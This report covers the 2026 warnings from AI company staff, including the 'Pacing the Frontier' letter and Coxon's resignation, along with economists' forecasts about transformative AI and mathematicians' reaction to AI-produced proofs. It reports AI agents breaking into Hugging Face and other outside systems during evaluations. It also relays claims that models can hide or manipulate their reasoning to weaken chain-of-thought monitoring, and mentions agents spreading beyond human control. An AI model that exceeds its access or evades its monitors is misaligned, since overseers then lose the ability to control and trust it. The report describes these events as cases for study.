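Researchers' views on the pace of development may have changed more than their views on risk. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, a majority supported slowing or stopping frontier development, which would be a large shift if the two samples and questions were comparable.

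## How did warnings from AI company staff reach the front pages in 2026?

Since at least 2022, AI researchers had reported a sizeable chance of catastrophe in anonymous surveys, but few people outside the field noticed. Signed statements reached a wider audience. Both the demands and the signatories changed between 2023 and 2026.

The first famous warning was a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. It called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so, and some of the listed signatories denied having signed, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, which AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) summarises as a call to treat the risk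 of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of the top US AI companies, though signing didn't commit them to changing anything they were doing.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) covered the launch, and the number of signatories later passed 50,000. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. This was the broadest group yet to sign a letter about AI safety, but its size was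 little evidence of what staff at AI companies thought.

### The July letter

By the summer of 2026, the companies were discussing a slowdown themselves. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal evaluation its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About a week later, Anthropic announced that its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

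Company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. They argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. Society might then need to buy time, but a company that slows down alone falls behind less careful rivals. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone down together, which would have to include a way to check that others were slowing. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

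The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Andrew Trask, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared the names with company headcounts on LinkedIn and calculated that the signatories were 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those headcounts presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher, but nobody has shown that it was a majority.

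The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories agreed on little beyond the request. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thought humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Both could sign because the wording was vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, complained about this vagueness. A reader could take "emerging risks" to mean more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, while a signatory might mean machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was too soft for the situation, but thought blunter language would have attracted fewer signatures.

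Some company leaders disagreed with the warnings. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an optimistic article in the Wall Street Journal that summer, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the letter. The Center for AI Safety quotes Zuckerberg as objecting that treating AI as too dangerous for wide use would lead to an extreme concentration of power.

### Six days in September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. The next day, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to pace development together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a long essay on Sunday 6 September.

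Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, expected the current speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, and warned that OpenAI's main way of checking on a model is becoming less reliable. The method is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning in training, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down.

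Pachocki, who helps to decide what OpenAI does, concluded that no company had solved these problems well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the industry shared safety standards. In the same essay, he explained that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. The July letter described the same dilemma. Ball also published an essay about AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports on both essays.

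On Tuesday 8 September, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. That evening Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Coxon wrote in a later post that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later, that post had 24.1 million views and the opening post had more than 150 million.

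Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the responses from other insiders. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had no figure for extinction but called the pace "frankly terrifying".

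Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee on the Wednesday. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Axios quotes his conditional prediction that humans will permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it "without more robust alignment".

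These warnings concerned future systems more than those already on sale. Coxon told CNN that the frightening prospect was AI that improves itself. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* notes that in August Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk from its current models as low. Many viewers probably missed this distinction between current and future systems.

By then the story had spread beyond the technology press. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. On 14 September the story led the evening news on ABC and NBC, which Bonilla (2026) criticised in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*. Yaktu's *Les géants de l'IA veulent créer leur propre organe de supervision* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were meanwhile working on a joint oversight body modelled on FINRA,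 the private body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

### Why September?

Coxon had less standing than several people who had given similar warnings before. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, Jan Leike led a safety team at OpenAI until he resigned in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Lichtenberg finds that none of these episodes, nor the July letter, drew as quick a response from politicians of both parties as Coxon's warning did.

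| Warning | AI break-in already public? | Public opinion on data centres | Time to next US national election | Said AI could kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | No | Hardly measured | 6 months | No |
| Sharma, February 2026 | No | Turning against | 9 months | No |
| July 2026 letter | Yes | Majority against | 3 months | No |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Yes | Majority against | 2 months | Yes |

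The Hugging Face incident gave people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, considers this one reason that Coxon's message spread. But the incident had already been public for seven weeks, and the letter that followed it a week later drew much less attention. The incident was at least fresh in people's minds, because OpenAI had just published a new technical report on it, as had researchers at METR and Redwood Research (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #80*, 1 September).

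Anger about data centres also can't explain why September was so different from July, because it was already widespread by July. Lichtenberg cites three separate trackers that found opinion turning into majority opposition in February and March 2026, and on 18 July protesters held 142 demonstrations against data centres across 42 states. People who already resented the industry over electricity bills may well have been readier to believe the worst of it, which would help explain why Coxon's post did better than Sharma's.

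The election explains even less, because July was also campaign season and Leike resigned less than six months before a presidential election. The approaching vote may have kept the story going once it had started. Politicians were looking for issues in September, and Senators Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders both took up the subject within days.

Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he got none of them. This sacrifice made the warning more credible, but most people can't have known about it when they first shared the post. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed it the next day, when the post already had more than 115 million views.

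The number of people speaking out is a more plausible explanation, but the July letter had over a thousand signatories, including more senior ones. That letter described systems "beyond our ability to understand or control", while Coxon and Hubinger wrote about AI killing everyone. Plain language isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the 2023 statement used the word "extinction" and had the backing of the AI companies' heads. In 2023, though, no AI had broken into another company, and ordinary readers had less reason to take the word literally.

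Hubinger's reply is the best-supported cause of the front-page coverage. It came early and received 40.2 million views, compared with 24.1 million for the post it quoted. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport describes the resignation as nothing unusual and the colleagues' replies as the real shock. Companies usually deny what a departing employee says about them, but here a senior employee confirmed it under his own name the same evening. Still, the reply might have gone unnoticed if Coxon's post had not already been spreading.

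Mowshowitz, in *AI #185*, offers a broader theory that a "preference cascade" was under way before Coxon resigned. In a preference cascade, many people hide a view they share because they expect ridicule or trouble at work. Each person who speaks makes it safer for others, until a small event prompts many to speak at once. Some of the evidence fits this theory. Nearly a quarter of the July letter's first signatories had withheld their names, and Coxon said that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. However, Hinton, Musk and Amodei had been giving alarming probabilities in public for some time. The theory is also about people who were already worried, so it explains the many replies from insiders better than the interest of millions of outsiders.

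Publicity and luck probably also mattered. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story around the time Coxon posted, and interviews followed immediately. Lichtenberg also describes research on information cascades, in which people copy those before them instead of judging for themselves. A cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which large accounts share a post first. Because only one of so many warnings succeeded, nobody can say how often the same post would have failed. The incident, the data-centre backlash and Hubinger's support all preceded most of the post's views, but how much each contributed is conjecture.

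### Doubts about the messengers

Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a price that could value it at $2 trillion, and some people suspected that the warnings were advertising, since a product that might end the world would have to be powerful. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had already coined the term "doom trolling" for this kind of message from AI companies, according to Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'*. On the right, The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* called the affair "an op" to bring in more government regulation, though it added that people should take the concerns seriously. Bonilla suspected regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

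Coxon answered that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had attacked that company in the same post. Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the share sale had made them rich, which is a fair question because his statement didn't commit him to giving anything up. Hubinger's statement is harder to explain as marketing, because few investors want to hear that a company has no plan for controlling its main future product.

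The suspicion is more plausible about the companies than about individual employees. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. If he is right, there is reason to doubt OpenAI's sincerity, but also reason to doubt that the company spreads fear in order to be regulated. That theory could still be true if OpenAI wants only some rules, which is possible.

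Other critics complained that Coxon had offered no evidence. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or an example of a leader ignoring a warning, and quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who thought vague fear would produce terrible policy. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, stressed that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Coxon did not really dispute the lack of evidence. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but was worried about what competition would make it do later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes him as claiming that safety work at both companies is genuine but inadequate to the pressure around it. So he was giving an informed opinion, and readers who treated him as a whistleblower misunderstood him. Pachocki's account of failing monitoring methods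 was much more specific, but far fewer people discussed it.

The insiders' numbers deserve similar caution. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of extinction. Some people who quote such odds also count the collapse of civilisation in them. Hubinger's 10% reflects how worried Hubinger is, and another expert with the same information could have said 1%.

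The insiders who gave these warnings may also not have formed their views independently, and their agreement is weaker evidence if they learned the same arguments from each other. The self-selection that can skew surveys of AI researchers applies to AI safety teams too, and some insiders have known each other for years. Christiano, for instance, wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. The July signatures are consistent with self-selection, since Anthropic attracts people who care about safety and its staff were about five times as likely to sign as Google DeepMind's.

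But the doubt applies less to Coxon and Pachocki, whose work was making models more capable. A shared belief in superintelligence also produces competition as well as warnings. Coxon said Anthropic was racing because it believed itself to be the only responsible company, as Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped colleagues justify pressing ahead. If the insiders have talked each other into overestimating AI, the same mistake is driving the race they want governments to slow.

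## Why did economists start preparing for transformative AI?

Most economists don't work for AI companies, and until recently many of them doubted that AI would change the economy much. On 13 July 2026, two weeks before AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, called for urgent preparation for a transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution. Economists can think such a transformation is unlikely and still want to prepare for it. In a survey that ended in February 2026, the typical economist expected American growth to stay close to its recent pace until 2050.

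### Why economists expected slow effects

Many economists expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity had. Cars and personal computers also took decades to show up in productivity statistics.

Automation has created work as well as destroyed it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, describes a framework that Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, developed with Pascual Restrepo. In this framework, a technology takes over some tasks and creates others, so it could increase or reduce the total number of jobs. For instance, a law firm that drafts contracts with AI may need fewer junior lawyers, but cheaper contracts may attract clients who previously couldn't afford a lawyer.

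In 2024, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by only about 0.07 percentage points a year. Such estimates depend on how many tasks AI can profitably take over and how much it saves on each. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.75%, or about 0.075 points a year over a decade. Acemoglu's estimate was low because he judged most tasks exposed to AI to be low in value, hard to automate reliably, or both.

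*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) compares this with other estimates. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on their assumptions about adoption and the share of tasks that AI could profitably do. Effects are far larger in models where AI automates research as well as production, because higher output funds more AI, which produces more ideas and raises output again. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave about a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives, even though Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away. Economists who accept the same theory can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much AI will be able to do.

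Economists also saw little reason to worry in the employment data. *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, reports that they preferred other explanations even when AI seemed to be having an effect. They blamed rising graduate unemployment on high interest rates and an uncertain economy. When companies attributed layoffs to AI, economists often suspected executives of "AI-washing" to deflect blame from themselves.

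### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. It described three levels that AI might reach by 2030, and respondents estimated how likely each was to best match reality. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people, even if it wasn't widely used.

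| Scenario for 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driving taxis anywhere people can drive | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
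| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks better than humans; years of research in months or days | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

(The percentages are averages within each group.)

Respondents then forecast the American economy under each scenario. They also gave an unconditional forecast that accounted for their uncertainty about which scenario would happen.

| Economists' median forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
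|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households, 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

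Economists expected some boost from AI. Their overall growth forecast of 2.5% is close to the recent average of 2.4%, but higher than most official and private forecasts for the late 2020s, which are about 2%. Even in the rapid scenario, they forecast less growth than the average of about 4% in the United States between 1951 and 1973. AI experts forecast 5.3% for the late 2040s in that scenario, but no group's median came close to the 30% that some writers have discussed.

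The unemployment figures understate the effect on work, because people who give up looking for a job don't count as unemployed. By 2050, the share of adults in the labour force is 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Karger and colleagues estimate that this amounts to roughly 10 million lost jobs.

In the survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with academic co-authors, the most common reason economists gave for expecting modest growth was that businesses would adopt AI slowly and unevenly. They also expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset some of the gains, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres to limit how fast anyone could deploy AI. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

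### Why an unlikely scenario barely moves the forecast

If we weight the economists' growth forecast for each scenario by the probability they gave it, expected growth for 2025–2029 is about 2.5% (0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3). If we leave out the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most tasks, and scale up the other two probabilities so they sum to 1, expected growth is 2.3%. The possibility of the rapid scenario therefore adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

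If growth in the rapid scenario were 10%, the weighted average would be 3.4%. But each economist in the survey was asked for a median, the growth rate they thought actual growth was equally likely to be above or below. A median can stay the same however extreme one of the possible outcomes is. Suppose Lena gives the probabilities above and is sure that growth will be 2.0% if AI progress is slow and 2.6% if it is moderate. Her median is 2.6% whether she expects 3.3% or 30% in the rapid scenario, but her average would be 2.5% in the first case and 6.2% in the second. An ordinary overall forecast is therefore not evidence that economists rule out an extraordinary outcome.

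(The weighted average for the whole group is only a rough check, because it combines average probabilities with median growth rates. The median economist gave the rapid scenario 10%, not 14%.)

The low probability of rapid progress is only part of the explanation. Even if economists had been certain of the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast would have been 3.3%. But they were much less sure of that figure. For the late 2040s, the median economist's range for growth under rapid progress was 1% to 7%. The economists' combined forecasts also gave about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force by then.

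### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they expected different amounts of AI progress. Karger and colleagues found the opposite in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. Disagreement about what would happen within a given AI scenario accounted for 16.1% of the total variation, while disagreement about how likely each scenario was accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

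This comparison depends on the economists imagining the same thing when they read "rapid". If one pictures AI that only just meets the description and another pictures superintelligence, their disagreement about AI will look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues doubt that this happened often, because respondents' written explanations suggested that they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways. Karger and colleagues are more open to the possibility that the historical charts in the survey shifted forecasts towards past growth rates.

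The sample is another reason for caution. Only about 3% of the experts the team contacted completed the survey. The institute calls the 69 "leading economists", but just two came from the list of well-known economists, and the group as a whole was younger and less cited than the economists invited. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference, but it can't correct for other ways in which people willing to spend eight hours forecasting AI may differ from those who aren't.

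### "We Must Act Now"

The July statement had four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who was on leave at Anthropic, and Cunningham, by then at METR. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it. The statement makes three claims:

- AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
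- This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It could put many people out of work but also greatly raise living standards.
- Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" so that it complements people.

The first two claims are only about what "may" or "could" happen, so an economist who gives rapid progress a 5% chance could sign. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the breadth of support to this vagueness. Signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson on the right. Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed. According to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, they included Joseph Stiglitz and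 Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve.

Signatories still disagree about how much AI will raise productivity and what companies should build. Brynjolfsson expects much larger productivity gains than Acemoglu. Acemoglu regards the pursuit of AGI as a plan to displace people from meaningful work, yet executives from companies pursuing AGI signed the same text he did.

The statement doesn't name any policies, and fewer people would probably have signed it if it had. In the earlier survey, 71.8% of economists supported a retraining programme for displaced workers, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a government job guarantee. Public support for the job guarantee was much higher, at 57.1%.

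Economists disagreed about whether AI would destroy jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal survey from a month before the statement. Of the 16 leading economists surveyed, eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains.

### Why Acemoglu signed

Acemoglu signed despite having estimated that AI would have only a small effect on productivity. A technology that does little for productivity can still harm workers if companies use it to replace people at tasks where it is barely cheaper. In his 2024 paper, Acemoglu already expected workers' share of income to fall as productivity rose.

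He said he signed mainly because of the ending, which calls for steering AI towards complementing people, as he had argued for more than a decade. He had declined to sign the organisers' first version and helped to revise it. His signature therefore doesn't show that he now expects AI to transform the economy.

*‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that recent advances had made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption. In August he praised AI's progress in mathematics and said that only someone with their "head in the sand" could still call it a stochastic parrot, meaning a program that strings words together without understanding. But he still saw little evidence of wide adoption outside programming, and noted that employment in customer service had barely changed.

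### What changed?

New employment data is a weak explanation for why economists started preparing. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Brynjolfsson's newer dashboard, which follows 4.6 million workers, shows employment for this group shrinking by more than 4% a year. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

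Other researchers question whether AI is the cause. A Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline wasn't linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes two 2026 studies in which job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. That timing fits rising interest rates better than AI. Total employment doesn't show whether AI is responsible; in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy*, the Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) pointed out that job creation was near zero in 2025, but so was growth in the labour force.

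Economists disagree about which jobs are exposed to AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they differed most for the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. Some measures estimate what AI could do in a job, while others count what workers already use it for.

Better AI models are a more convincing explanation. In April 2026, Casselman reported in the New York Times that economists saw no disruption of the labour market yet, but were increasingly convinced that it would come and that policymakers were unprepared. In February 2026, the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the economists' survey. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but growth forecasts were about the same. These results are consistent with economists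 taking AI more seriously without expecting much more growth, though the two samples differed, so the results may not reflect a change of mind.

The organisers justified acting mostly by pointing to uncertainty. Korinek argued that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Robert Seamans of New York University, quoted in Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, wanted the country to discuss policies in case work changes a lot within two to five years.

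Preparing for rapid AI progress can make sense even if such progress is unlikely. In a hypothetical case, a retraining system costs $10 billion to set up, saves $200 billion if AI progress is rapid, and is useless otherwise. If the chance of rapid progress is 14%, the expected saving is $28 billion, so the system is worth building even though it will probably go unused.

None of this was new to the organisers. Brynjolfsson had worked on the subject for about 15 years, and Korinek had co-written a review of explosive-growth models by 2023. The new development in July was a text that sceptics such as Acemoglu would also sign, so some of the apparent change in economists' opinions may reflect careful wording.

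### The economists who objected

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution replied to the statement with "You must be kidding". He was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. His objection is that preparation can do harm. Suppose the new policy in the retraining example also delayed useful AI, at a cost of $40 billion if progress turned out not to be rapid. The expected cost of the delay would be about $34 billion, more than the expected saving.

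In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, the economics writer Smith (2026) explained that he declined to sign because the statement doesn't say what anyone should do. He feared that readers would later associate him with proposals he had never seen. Brad DeLong, an economist who republished the post, called this "a very fair point". Smith agreed that AI poses a severe security threat that requires action, but thought doing nothing might be the best economic policy.

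On his blog, Noahpinion, Smith also argued that steering is impossible because inventors can't know whether their technology will replace workers or help them. James Watt couldn't have predicted most uses of steam power. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists, but their hiring and pay then rose. Smith added that employment rates for young adults were about the same as before ChatGPT, and that one study found companies that adopt AI hire more than others in their industry. That finding doesn't establish that AI increases hiring, since growing companies may be more willing to buy new technology.

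Smith's argument is strong against a committee that approves or rejects inventions, but weaker against tax changes. Some researchers argue that existing tax rules favour machines over workers, because companies can deduct spending on automation while governments tax labour. Removing that advantage wouldn't require predicting what an invention will do. Acemoglu also wants to reconsider how governments tax capital gains compared with wages.

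Andrew McAfee, who has written books and founded a company with Brynjolfsson, objected for different reasons. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026), he called the statement too timid about AI's progress and said he would have replaced "may" with a stronger word, although he doubted that AI would transform the economy by 2030. He disliked that it mentioned job losses before higher living standards, and he rejected what he called "upstream governance", which means making rules before anyone knows the effects. In his rewritten version, he asked leaders to build the ability to respond quickly once problems appear.

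One reader answered that after more than a decade, Congress had still done nothing about social media's harm to children. A slow government might still have time to respond if AI's effects take as long to arrive as most of the surveyed economists expect, but it might not in the rapid scenario.

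## How have mathematicians and other scholars responded?

The economists who signed "We Must Act Now" were mostly preparing for changes that had not happened yet, but mathematicians already had AI that could solve some of their hardest problems. Most of the mathematicians' public statements in 2026 are about how this affects their field, including what mathematics is for, who gets the credit and how students learn. A mathematician can have these worries without fearing that AI will harm society, and vice versa.

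### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, issued a joint declaration. Tao (2026), one of the 25, explained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions and that the group skipped a wider consultation because the matter was urgent.

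The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. In the past, solving a famous problem usually took new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until a student could learn them from a textbook. The solution mattered mainly as a sign that understanding had improved. If an AI produces a 400-page proof and a computer confirms that it is correct, mathematicians will know that the theorem is true but may not have learned a method they could use elsewhere. The medallists fear that producing such results ever faster could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

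They also complain that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. Training is another concern. Supervisors often suggest a problem because working on it will develop a student's skills, which won't happen if an AI does the work.

AI safety researchers use "misalignment" for an AI system that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The medallists use it for a conflict between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians. They also mention wider problems for society, but their example is people losing sight of what their work was meant to achieve, not losing control of AI. They don't forecast when AI will reach any level of ability. Their signatures are therefore strong evidence of what they think AI can do now, but almost no evidence of their AI timelines or their fear of extinction. Tao's other warnings are similar. For example, Math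 Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* quotes his view that mathematicians face a peril severe enough to make them "reimagine what it means to be a mathematician".

### Mathematicians who disagreed

More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts, a blog on which mathematicians discuss AI. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that mathematics is in crisis but thought the letter treated one attitude to the subject as the right one. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding largely in order to solve problems. An AI that solves the problems first threatens the second group more directly.

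Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Nguyen agreed that understanding is the point of mathematics, but argued that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before. For example, they came to accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spanning thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Making sense of an AI's proof may likewise take many mathematicians working together.

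This reply assumes that enough people will volunteer. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's mathematical advisers called the papers "the beginning, not the completion". Some people did volunteer. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI and science, describes a website where mathematicians can correct the papers' unclear proofs and missing citations.

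In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford admitted to fearing for mathematicians' jobs, but complained that many statements confuse this fear with arguments about the aims of research. Juhász argued that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand the subject, not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), the economist Cowen was similarly disturbed that fewer economists might carry their subject's ideas in their heads, but expected AI to bring economics enormous benefits.

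A dispute at the California Institute of Technology shows how divided mathematicians were and what a compromise might look like. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, students planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to try to solve open problems, and Anthropic promised $1 million in computing credits. About 2,000 people signed a letter against the event, and about as many applied to take part or judge. Tao and a Caltech professor got the two sides talking, and they agreed that teams would instead look for better proofs of old results, such as one whose proof fills an entire 1963 issue of a journal, and then spend two months writing them up with mentors. This format uses AI for the purpose that the medallists said the companies had forgotten. Both AI companies dropped out.

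### Who gets the credit?

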